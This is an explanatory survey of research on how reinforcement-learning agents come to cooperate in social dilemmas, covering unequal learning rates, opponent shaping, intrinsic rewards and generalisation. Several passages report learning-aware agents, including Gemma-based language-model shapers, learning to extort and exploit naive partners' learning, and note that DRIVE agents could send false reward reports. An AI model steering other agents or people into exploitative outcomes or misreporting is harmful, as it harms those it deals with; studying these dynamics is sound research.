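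The population settles at generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and in this game forgives about half of all defections. Its reciprocity is 1/2, the threshold at which an agent neither gains nor loses by cooperating more. If the population forgave more often, an agent would gain by defecting. In the simulation, a few agents began to exploit the others' forgiveness, and most of the population responded by forgiving less.

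Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by swapping the two populations' learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The population that started with unequal rates still reached cooperation after switching to low, equal rates, and the one that started with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to unequal rates. The unequal rates therefore mattered mainly during the early collapse.

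Unequal learning rates also helped populations recover from a disturbance. When the researchers displaced random groups of agents from generous tit-for-tat, populations with unequal rates recovered in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates recovered in none of their 500.

Unequal learning rates can't create reciprocity, and they don't help if the benefit of cooperation is too small relative to its cost. In populations of only ten agents, outcomes varied from run to run. The agents also knew exactly how their payoff against the whole population would change, which a real learner would have to estimate. Estimation errors might help, since an equal-rate population also reached cooperation when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to the updates, though an isolated pair of noisy learners still learned to defect.

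### Changing partners, and luck

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) kept the learning rates equal and changed how the agents met. Their 1,000 gradient learners played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, in encounters that averaged 10,000 rounds. Agents in fixed pairs eventually averaged slightly more than 1 per round. When each agent met a random partner before every update, the population's average payoff fell at first, then rose to 3.

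The recovery again depended on agents that resembled tit-for-tat. Early on, most partners did not reward cooperation, so agents learned to defect. Once defection was common, the remaining reciprocal agents gained by becoming more cooperative and forgiving, which gave defectors a reason to cooperate.

Equal learning rates lead to cooperation in McAvoy and colleagues' model but to defection in Wolfe and Plotkin's. One likely reason is that agents in McAvoy and colleagues' model learn from one partner at a time. A constant defector that meets another defector can't become any less cooperative, but it becomes more cooperative if it next meets a reciprocal agent. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, an agent averages over all its partners before updating its strategy, so a defecting majority can cancel out the influence of a reciprocal minority. The studies' payoffs and starting strategies also differ,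 so this can only be part of the explanation.

Agents sometimes do better with fixed partners than with changing ones. In a game where each pair must settle who gets the preferred outcome, fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff, while randomly matched agents struggled. Changing partners also doesn't help if every agent starts out always defecting, because no agent ever meets one that rewards cooperation.

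Random matching did, however, solve a prisoner's dilemma that violates the condition 2R > T + S. With R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, taking turns to exploit each other gives each agent an average reward of 4 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Large randomly matched groups learned to take turns, while most fixed pairs learned to defect.

Two learners with identical settings still have different experiences. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how much this matters for a pair of agents that remember the previous round and learn by trial and error. They first removed luck by replacing each update with its average effect. At most 40 to 50 per cent of starting estimates then led to the cooperative strategy Pavlov.

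The share rose above 80 per cent when random fluctuations were restored. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that fluctuations move pairs out of constant defection more easily than out of Pavlov. The agents had to be patient, and without fluctuations they cooperated most only when exploration and learning rates were low. With one version of the algorithm, cooperation took around a million steps to become common.

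Selfish learners can escape defection by learning at unequal rates, but agents with equal rates can also escape it through changes of partner or by chance.

### Anticipating what a partner will learn

None of these agents anticipates how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. Agents that do are called learning-aware, and the best-known early method for building them is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues presented in 2018.

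Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

This treats θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead assumes that the partner is about to take a naive learning step of size α, and evaluates the return after that step. In the form that Meulemans and colleagues analyse, with one step of look-ahead, the direction is

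d/dθ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂)

If each policy has a single parameter, the chain rule turns this into

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + α × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

with the derivatives of V₁ evaluated after the partner's expected step. The first term is the naive one. The second multiplies the effect of the partner's policy on my return by my influence on the direction in which the partner learns.

If Wolfe and Plotkin's game lasted only one round, that influence would be zero, because cooperating would lower the partner's payoff by *c* whatever I did. A LOLA agent would therefore learn to defect, as a naive one would. In the repeated game, the partner gains *br* − *c* from each extra act of cooperation, where *r* is now my reciprocity. If I raise *r* from 0.4 to 0.6, the partner's gain goes from −0.1 to +0.1, and a naive partner starts learning to cooperate. Unlike a naive gradient, LOLA can take into account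 how this change in the partner's learning benefits me.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) write in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that LOLA produces tit-for-tat when it plays itself, but that it needs to know the partner's learning rule, depends on noisy estimates of second derivatives, and accounts for only immediate effects on the partner's learning. Researchers now use "opponent shaping" for all methods that steer what other agents learn.

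### How extortion can become cooperation

An agent that can steer its partner's learning has no particular reason to steer it towards a fair outcome. Suppose a player in the game with *b* = 1 and *c* = 1/2 returns cooperation 60 per cent of the time and never forgives defection. Its reciprocity of 0.6 is above the threshold, so the partner does best by always cooperating. The long-run payoffs are:

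| The partner cooperates | Extorting player earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 |
| in half the rounds | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| always | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This is extortion. The partner's best response is to cooperate in every round, yet it receives 0.10, compared with the 0.50 each player would get if both always cooperated.

The scheme relies on a partner that cares only about its own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* describes an experiment in which people played against programs of this kind. Against the most extortionate program, a person's cooperation earned them a third of a cent for every cent it earned the program. They would earn the most by always cooperating, but could match the program's earnings only by defecting in every round.

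Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learn on their own to extort the naive learners they train with, even if the learning-aware agents always defect at the start. The naive learners update their policies after every batch of episodes. The learning-aware agent updates only after a long series of episodes, so it can observe how the naive learners change and learn which behaviour changes them to its benefit.

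When two agents that have learned extortion meet, both become more cooperative. The example above shows why this begins. Two players that return cooperation 60 per cent of the time and never forgive will end up defecting against each other. But each faces a partner with a reciprocity of 0.6, so each can increase its payoff by cooperating more.

The result depends on who trains together and what they have already learned:

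| Agents in training | Result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| A learning-aware agent with naive learners | The learning-aware agent extorts the naive ones |
| Two learning-aware agents that have already learned extortion | They become cooperative |
| A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents | The learning-aware agents cooperate with one another |
| A group of only learning-aware agents | Mutual defection |

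The last two rows are the most surprising. In a group of only learning-aware agents, no one updates during a series of episodes, so no agent can observe how its behaviour affects another's learning. Naive learners provide that information and make extortion profitable, which draws the learning-aware agents away from constant defection. Encounters with one another then make the learning-aware agents less extortionate. The naive learners don't share equally in the resulting cooperation, and in the neural-network version of the experiment, the learning-aware agents continued to extort them.

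This account also explains when LOLA works. With a few steps of look-ahead, the partner LOLA simulates is still similar to its actual partner, another LOLA agent. LOLA therefore learns both from shaping a naive learner and from facing an agent like itself, and it cooperates. With many steps, the simulated partner becomes an ordinary naive learner, so two LOLA agents try to extort each other and both receive little reward. When Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and paired it with a new naive learner, the policy extorted that learner.

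COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) needs neither the partner's parameters nor second derivatives. It treats the partner's learning as part of a longer game. Cooperating now may reduce the agent's reward but lead the partner to learn something useful, so COALA-PG credits each action with rewards from both the current episode and later ones.

A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so one action in one game has only a small effect on the update. COALA-PG adds up these effects across the batch, because averaging them would make the signal too weak to learn from. It also credits an action with later rewards in all the parallel games, because the naive learner carries what it has learned into all of them. In the same experiment, the whole group ended up defecting with M-FOS, an earlier method that gives too much weight to the current episode.

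### Adapting within a single game

The division into naive and learning-aware agents is rather artificial, since someone has to decide which agents update quickly and which slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without this division. Their learning agents all used the same algorithm, and each spent half its episodes playing with another learning agent. In the other half, it played against an opponent with a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was defined by the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome.

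Nobody told the agents what kind of partner they had, so to do well against an unfamiliar fixed strategy, an agent had to work out the strategy from the first few rounds and adapt within the 100-round episode. Researchers call this in-context learning because the agent changes its behaviour based on what it has seen, without changing its neural network's weights.

An agent that adapts like this resembles a naive learner on a short timescale. It also updates its weights between episodes, and those slower updates can teach it to exploit how other agents adapt. One agent therefore plays both of the roles that Meulemans and colleagues had assigned to different agents. Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages:

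1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each strategy and move towards the best response during the episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion.
3. They let two agents that had learned extortion train together, and both became more cooperative.

Agents trained on the full mixture also learned to cooperate with one another, whether they used a standard actor-critic algorithm or the researchers' own method, which learns to predict how a game will unfold.

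Mutual defection replaced cooperation when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when they kept the mixture but told each agent whom it was facing. An agent that knows its partner's identity doesn't need to adapt by observing it, so the partner can't profit by steering that adaptation.

The test without fixed strategies is less clear-cut than the one with revealed identities, because it also removed the initial training that one of the algorithms received. Even so, the experiment shows that agents with the same learning rule can escape defection if they have different partners and must learn about them as they play.

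### When shaping becomes exploitation

Lee and colleagues used machine learning to find the learning rule itself. Their method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), trains a neural network to update an agent's policy after each match. The network takes as input the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its matches, but not the partner's policy or learning rule. Its output raises or lowers the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation.

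Lee and colleagues tested DUOS over 50 matches of 20 rounds, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. When DUOS played a naive learner, both agents at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent.

Going by these figures, the naive learner received between 0.56 and 0.63 per round, when always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. This was worse for the learner than extortion in the strict sense, where cooperating is the partner's best response. It had reached this harmful policy through steps that each looked like an improvement.

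The naive learner's cooperation depended on how DUOS changed over time. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. COALA-PG agents behave similarly with naive partners. They cooperate enough early in a series to teach their partners to cooperate, then exploit that cooperation towards the end.

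Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds, and copies from different training runs did about as well. This is weaker evidence of self-interested cooperation than it looks, because copies played each other in 40 per cent of the training, and in those matches Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both payoffs. That removes the conflict of interest between them, so it isn't surprising that they learned to cooperate.

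Shaping also works between language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of agents based on a small version of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. In their baseline, both agents updated after every 20-round episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learned to defect and each earned 1 per round. The researchers then made one agent a shaper, which updated only after five episodes and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt.

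The shaper ended up earning 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, so the partner again did much worse than it would have by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Shaping worked whether the partner's initial chance of cooperating was about 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

The exploited partner doesn't learn to defect again, plausibly because it has too little experience of defecting. An agent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time rarely finds out that defecting would earn it a higher reward.

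Shaping can help both players when their interests are closer. In the Stag Hunt, 90 per cent of the baseline pairs settled on hunting hare, for an average reward of 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stag and earned about 3.96. Pairs also reached mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers had changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome.

### One agent that teaches another

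An agent designed to reciprocate can improve results for both players, even if its partner is an ordinary learner. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy. For the cooperative policy, the agent adds an estimate of its partner's reward to its own, and for the defecting policy, it subtracts that estimate. The agent never observes its partner's reward, so it estimates what it would receive if the two players swapped places.

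The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for a set number of steps, then returns to cooperation. This strategy is similar to tit-for-tat, but it can also work in games where no single action counts as defection.

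Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a standard PPO learner while both were still learning. The table gives the pair's total reward.

| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with the switching agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both players receive the lower one, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. Each player is therefore tempted to undercut the other by one.

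The threat of defection was essential in the prisoner's dilemma. A version of the agent that always used the cooperative policy earned 0.7 per round, while the PPO learner earned 3.7 by exploiting it.

These results show that one suitably designed agent can change what a selfish partner learns. They don't explain how such an agent would arise, because its designers built concern for the partner into its cooperative policy. Meulemans and colleagues address that question more directly with learning-aware agents that maximise only their own rewards.

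### Does it work in grid worlds?

Nearly all the evidence on unequal learners comes from games with two moves. The main exception is CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup that Meulemans and colleagues created. Players can zap each other, which freezes the target for a few steps. Morri and colleagues used a version played on a 4-by-5 grid.

COALA-PG agents earned more in CleanUp-lite than agents trained with earlier methods. When they played naive learners, the COALA-PG agents zapped more and cleaned less than the learners did. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there was less zapping overall and more apples grew. When COALA-PG agents that had trained in a mixed group played each other, they earned more than agents trained by the earlier methods, divided the cleaning more fairly and rarely zapped.

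This is the best evidence that learning awareness can work when cooperation takes many coordinated steps. But it rests on five training runs, and the naive learners could not start from scratch because they would have learned too slowly to be shaped. In a larger game, a partner's response to shaping might take even longer to appear.

Other methods have had less success. When Morri and colleagues paired their switching agent with a PPO learner in CleanUp-lite, the agent zapped far more often than the always-cooperative version did with a copy of itself. The PPO learner cleaned a little more than it did with another PPO learner. The pair's total reward averaged 16, compared with 14 for two PPO learners and 18 when the agent always used its cooperative policy. Results varied so much between runs that these differences may not mean much, but they give no sign that punishment helped. The players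 mainly needed to coordinate in this game, and zapping a partner froze it, which stopped it from cleaning.

In the Coin Game, DUOS ended up with a rule almost identical to an ordinary policy gradient and did not learn to shape its partner. It finished third of five methods. Lee and colleagues had to use a simpler form of their rule here because the game has too many states to adjust the policy separately in each one.

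Larger groups also make it harder to reward or punish a single player. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated thousands of agents, but each game had only two players, so an agent could reward or punish its partner without affecting anyone else. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players for this reason. In a seven-player game of Harvest, an agent that strips a patch in response to overharvesting also hurts the players who held back. It could use a beam to punish only the offender, but then it alone would bear the burden of punishing while the whole group benefited.

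## Does changing the agents' rewards solve the dilemma or remove it?

Researchers usually try to make selfish learners cooperate by training them on more than their own score. An agent still gets a reward of 1 for picking an apple, but its updates also take into account how the other players are doing. Researchers call the score from the game extrinsic reward and the added part intrinsic reward, and they usually judge the group on extrinsic reward alone. The method often works by that measure, but this may not show that the agents solved the dilemma, because an agent trained to value other players' rewards may no longer have any reason to defect.

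### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues adapted a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In a game with *N* players who each receive a single reward, player *i*'s utility is

rᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other players. The coefficient α sets the penalty for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The coefficient β sets the penalty for having more, or guilt.

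Suppose three players earn 10, 6 and 2, with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. The middle player is 4 behind one player and 4 ahead of the other, so its utility is 6 − (5/2 × 4) − (0.05/2 × 4) = −4.1. The top player gets 10 − (0.05/2 × 12) = 9.7, and the bottom player gets 2 − (5/2 × 12) = −28. Being behind therefore lowers a player's utility far more than being ahead by the same amount.

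In a grid world, players earn rewards at different moments. Two players who take turns picking apples would look unequal at every step, although they end up with the same amount. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which each player updates at every step:

e(*t*) = γλ × e(*t* − 1) + r(*t*)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. If γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an apple adds 1 to an agent's smoothed reward when the agent picks it, and still adds 0.32 ten steps later. This makes guilt stronger than β = 0.05 suggests. An agent that stays ahead of everyone is penalized for the same apple at every step, and those penalties add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.891), or nearly half the apple's value.

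Guilt discourages defection directly by lowering what defectors gain from getting ahead, while envy does so indirectly by giving agents a reason to fine players who are ahead of them. Which helps more depends on the game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned far more than selfish groups, with two agents consistently doing the cleaning, but envy brought no improvement. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious.

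Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what agents learn from each penalty. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that clearing waste produces apples for the others, which reduces its guilt. In Harvest, guilt rises and falls with the changing arrangement of apples, so agents learn little from it about restraint. A fine, however, hits an agent when and where it over-harvests. But each fine takes 50 points from its target, and fines cancelled much of the group's gain in apples.

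Later comparisons are less favourable. Wei and colleagues found that inequity-averse pairs in Cleanup collected about 140 apples per episode, compared with 120 for selfish pairs. In the single-seed Harvest comparison, they collected about 430, fewer than the selfish pairs' 490.

### Altruism and the split of rewards

Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how someone wants rewards divided between themselves and others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) express it as an angle, the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to one's own. Each agent has a target angle, where 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means an equal split, and 90° means all of it goes to the others. The agent's utility is its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the difference between the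 target and actual angles.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Every agent had the same target in some populations, while in others the targets varied around an average.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
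|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Giving agents a preference for equal splits barely helped in Cleanup. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so equal shares of a small total meet a 45° agent's target as well as equal shares of a large one.

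Populations of pure altruists earned more reward but divided it very unequally. Every agent preferred that others receive the rewards, but some agents still had to collect them, so a few specialized in collecting apples while most worked for the group.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences produce better all-round agents. Their evidence for diversity itself is weaker than it may appear from the table, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. The high scores in the last row could come from the average target rather than the variation around it. At an average of 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the varied populations did only slightly better, and the results differed considerably between runs.

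Wei and colleagues combine altruism and fairness in one formula:

utility = (*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight *a* measures selfishness. At ρ = 1 the utility is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalize unequal returns. With *a* = ½ and ρ = ½, returns of 64 and 16 give a utility of (4 + 2)² = 36, while returns of 40 each give 40. The agents apply the formula to the rewards that follow an action, whereas inequity-averse agents use rewards they have already received.

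In Cleanup with the unreliable beam, both agents in these pairs cleaned in nine of ten runs, and the pairs collected 310 apples. When pairs were trained on their average reward, both agents never cleaned in the same run, and the pairs collected about 180 apples. Neither altruism nor fairness was enough alone. Increasing altruism led agents to clean more, but when they gave their own returns very little weight, equality fell sharply, much as it did among the 90° agents. Increasing fairness spread the work and rewards more evenly without much changing the total amount of cleaning.

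### Shared reward and payments

The simplest change is to give every agent the group's total reward, and SocialJax showed that this raises returns in all nine of its environments. But Hughes and colleagues reject it as a baseline because it "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". They add that credit assignment gets harder as the group grows, and that in practice the group's total reward may be private.

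Payments change the rewards an agent receives from others without changing its motives. Du and colleagues review several forms. In gifting, agents can hand over part of their own reward as an ordinary action. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent learns which of the other agents' actions to pay for, and bears the cost. Contracts let an agent commit to paying another for agreed behavior, such as cleaning the river.

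*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIVE, a method that doesn't need the size of incentives to be set in advance. When an agent's latest step goes at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. DRIVE then adds this difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's. If there are several neighbours, DRIVE uses the lowest difference.

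In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, a defector reports 4, and a partner it has repeatedly exploited replies with 0 − 4 = −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the partner with 4, which swaps the temptation and sucker's payoffs. Cooperating now yields 3 against a cooperator, where defecting yields 0, and 4 against a defector, where defecting yields 1.

Altmann and colleagues compared methods while rescaling the game's rewards during training, which keeps the payoffs in the same order. DRIVE kept agents cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two or four players, and Harvest with twelve. Cooperation weakened only briefly, when the rescaled rewards came close to zero. MATE, an earlier method with a fixed payment, did about as well as DRIVE under constant rewards but usually failed when they changed. With the payoffs in the table above, MATE's payment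 must be at least 1, which rises to 10 if every payoff is ten times as large.

Inequity aversion never beat ordinary learning in Coins under changing rewards, and it failed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma even when rewards were constant. This is probably because Altmann and colleagues used a guilt weight of β = 0.05, taken from the grid-world experiments. In their version of the payoff table, cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile only if β exceeds 1/3. Scaling the payoffs doesn't change that threshold, so it can't explain the failure in the prisoner's dilemma.

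The methods make very different demands on the agents:

| Method | Who adopted it | What each agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | most or all of the group | every player's smoothed reward |
| Envy | one agent of five was enough in Harvest | every player's smoothed reward |
| Social value orientation | the whole population, with equal or varied targets | the others' average smoothed reward |
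| Altruism and fairness | both players | the other player's rewards |
| Shared reward | everyone | the group's total reward |
| LIO | agents able to pay others | the others' actions, and their policies or a model of them |
| DRIVE | everyone, reporting truthfully | neighbours' rewards, or differences from them |

DRIVE relies on truthful reports, which selfish agents may have reason not to send. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a defector can avoid its penalty for a time by sending no report, and that false replies could undermine cooperation. They expect an agent that stays silent to lose more in the long run, but if no agent complies, the original dilemma returns.

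### When players have unequal opportunities

Comparing rewards makes sense if a player with more must have behaved more selfishly. That inference fails when the players had different opportunities to begin with. Demir and colleagues tested what happens then in four altered environments:

- Coins with unequal rewards: one player gets 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. The better-paid player loses 3 when the other takes its coin, while the reverse costs only 1.
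- Harvest with unequal rewards: five players get 1.5 per apple and five get 0.5.
- Coins with unequal effects: when one particular player takes a coin of the wrong colour, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.
- Harvest with unequal beams: five of the ten players have a wider beam for removing others from the game.

Schelling diagrams, drawn separately for each type of player, showed that defecting still paid more than cooperating in all four.

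With the two unequal prisoners, envy backfires by making betrayal more attractive to the one with a record. If he testifies against a silent partner, his own sentence falls from 6 years to 5 and his partner's rises from 1 to 3. With envy at α = 1, staying silent is worth −6 − 5 = −11 to him, because he serves 5 years more than a partner who also cooperated. Testifying is worth −5 − 2 = −7, so envy raises his gain from betrayal from 1 to 4.

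The results in Harvest were similar. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Under social value orientation with a target of 45°, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward agents because removing them narrowed the gap.

Demir and colleagues propose three corrections. They first rescale each agent's smoothed reward to its own range:

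(current value − lowest value so far) / (highest value so far − lowest value so far)

When the full range of payoffs is known, this gives each prisoner 1 for successful betrayal, 0.67 for mutual silence, 0.33 for mutual betrayal and 0 for being betrayed. Two silent prisoners now count as equal, so neither has reason to envy the other. The researchers also give each agent its own multiplier on the social penalty, usually a larger one for agents with more influence on the game. In Harvest with inequity aversion, the multiplier was 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward ones. An agent learns how others are doing only from players it can see, who also pass on their latest estimates for players it can't see.

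In Coins with unequal rewards, ordinary learners took every coin they could and averaged a return of about zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but less from the agent with higher rewards. With the corrections, both agents learned to take only their own coins. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the corrected methods gave higher returns, and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the others. The corrections also sped up cooperation in Coins with unequal effects and brought the two types of agent closer together in Harvest with unequal beams.

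These results come from ten runs per method. The experiments compare the original methods with versions that contain all three corrections, so we can't tell from them how much each correction contributed. The researchers chose the multipliers by hand and suggest that agents might learn them instead.

Rescaling also involves a judgement about fairness. Two agents that both reach the top of their own range count as equal even if one receives three times as much reward. This suits a designer who wants to detect defection, but it hides the inequality from someone who objects to unequal rewards in themselves.

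### The objection

Apart from payments, all these methods invite the same objection, which has four steps:

1. Players face a social dilemma only if the payoffs they act on give them a reason to defect, through greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).
2. A learner acts on whatever reward enters its updates, including any intrinsic part.
3. With enough concern for others in that reward, both greed and fear disappear.
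4. The learners are then playing a game without a dilemma, so their cooperation says nothing about how self-interested learners behave in the original one.

To test the third step, let each player add *w* times its partner's payoff to its own. In the table with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the new payoffs are:

| | *w* = 0 | Any *w* | *w* = 1/3 | *w* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 3 + 3*w* | 4 | 4.5 |
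| S | 0 | 4*w* | 1.33 | 2 |
| T | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P | 1 | 1 + *w* | 1.33 | 1.5 |

Greed requires 4 > 3 + 3*w*, and fear requires 1 + *w* > 4*w*. Both fail once *w* reaches 1/3, which is equivalent to the self-interest level of 0.75 for this game. When *w* is above 1/3, a player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Training both players on the sum of their rewards corresponds to *w* = 1, well above this threshold.

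DRIVE also removes both motives, and Altmann and colleagues say so. They describe mutual cooperation as the only Nash equilibrium of the altered game and regard this as normal reward design.

Inequity aversion, by contrast, leaves R and P unchanged, because the players are equal in both, and changes T to 4 − 4β and S to −4α. Greed disappears when β exceeds 1/4, but fear remains because −4α is always below 1, and envy makes it worse. Players with this much guilt are therefore in a Stag Hunt, where they still have to trust each other and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Hughes and colleagues make a similar theoretical argument for large groups, in which guilt makes cooperating the better short-term choice only when enough others already cooperate.

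The objection is weaker still for Harvest with one envious agent. The other four learn from their own extrinsic rewards, and they become more restrained because over-harvesting now gets them fined. Policing solves the dilemma for them. The fifth agent's willingness to give up reward to fine them is an assumption of the experiment.

One can also argue that changing the agents' rewards leaves the original dilemma in place. McKee and colleagues distinguish the "given" payoffs, set by the rules, from the "effective" payoffs, which reflect what a player cares about. The given game is still a dilemma, because a selfish newcomer could exploit the others. But this leaves unexplained why a player would have the helpful preference.

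Suppose each player could choose and both knew what the other had chosen. The table shows a player's own extrinsic payoff. The last row is for a binding promise to pay the other player 1.5 for cooperating.

| What players can adopt | Both adopt it | Only I do | Only the other does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, *w* = 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Guilt, β above 1/4 | 3 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
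| Promise to pay 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The choice of whether to be altruistic has the same payoffs as the original prisoner's dilemma, so a self-interested player would choose not to be. Guilt does not lower a player's payoff here, because a guilty player also defects when it expects its partner to defect. But this requires recognizing a selfish partner, and a player who wrongly trusts one gets 0.

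A selfish player would make the promise whether or not the other does. If only one player promises, the other cooperates to earn the 1.5, while the one who promised defects and keeps 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If both promise, both cooperate and the payments cancel out. Payments can therefore solve this dilemma for selfish players, as long as something enforces the promise, because a player would otherwise do better by keeping the money. The amount here is also fixed at 1.5, whereas players free to choose it would have an incentive to offer less.

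### One program for every player

The automated search in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* goes furthest in removing the dilemma, because one program controls every player. A language model writes that program, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the model's prompts, feedback and helper functions. The coding agent keeps changes that improve a chosen score. In ten-player Cleanup, the score was either the group's efficiency or the return of the worst-off player.

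With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the search raised efficiency from 1.93 to 3.20. Under this objective, the programs assigned some players to clean permanently. The worst-off player averaged −211 points because players lose points for cleaning.

When the search's objective was to raise the worst-off player's return, that return rose to 290 and efficiency hardly fell. In three of these four runs, the coding agent had told the second model to rotate the cleaning. In the fourth, all the players switched together between cleaning and eating. None of the four runs with efficiency as the objective included either fairness mechanism.

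The paper calls this cooperation "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". A self-interested player facing −211 would indeed do better by standing still. Even under rotation, a player might gain by skipping its turn to clean while the other nine keep cleaning in turn. The search shows that good schedules exist and that language models can find them, which is useful to anyone who controls all the players.

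### Where such preferences could come from

The main reply to the objection is that people do seem to have preferences like these. In a dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give an anonymous stranger. A purely self-interested person would give nothing, but Hughes and colleagues report that most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. Their guilty agents behaved similarly in a grid-world version, pressing a button that gave away apples even though this could only lower their own extrinsic reward. Building such preferences into agents is a reasonable starting point for explaining how people who have them manage a shared resource. The agents must still learn how to clean a river or when to leave an apple unpicked.

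The reply doesn't explain how the preferences arose, but researchers can model that too. Du and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which an evolutionary process, rather than the experimenters, set the intrinsic rewards. Cooperation emerged in a version where selection acted on groups as well as individuals.

The altruism row of the table above suggests why this might be needed. In a mixed pair, the altruist gets 0 and the selfish player gets 4, so selection between individuals favours selfishness. A pair of altruists gets 3 each and a selfish pair gets 1 each, so selection between groups can favour altruism. This would explain the altruistic preference without assuming it, provided that competition between groups outweighs the advantage selfish individuals have within them.

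## Does learned cooperation hold with unfamiliar partners?

A high score among agents that trained together doesn't show how any of them would behave with unfamiliar partners. When everyone in a group cooperates, an agent that always cooperates behaves exactly like one that would stop if others did, so the score is the same either way. The group may also rely on habits that work only among its own members. If two agents in Cleanup have learned to clean and three to eat, a new group of only eaters will run out of apples.

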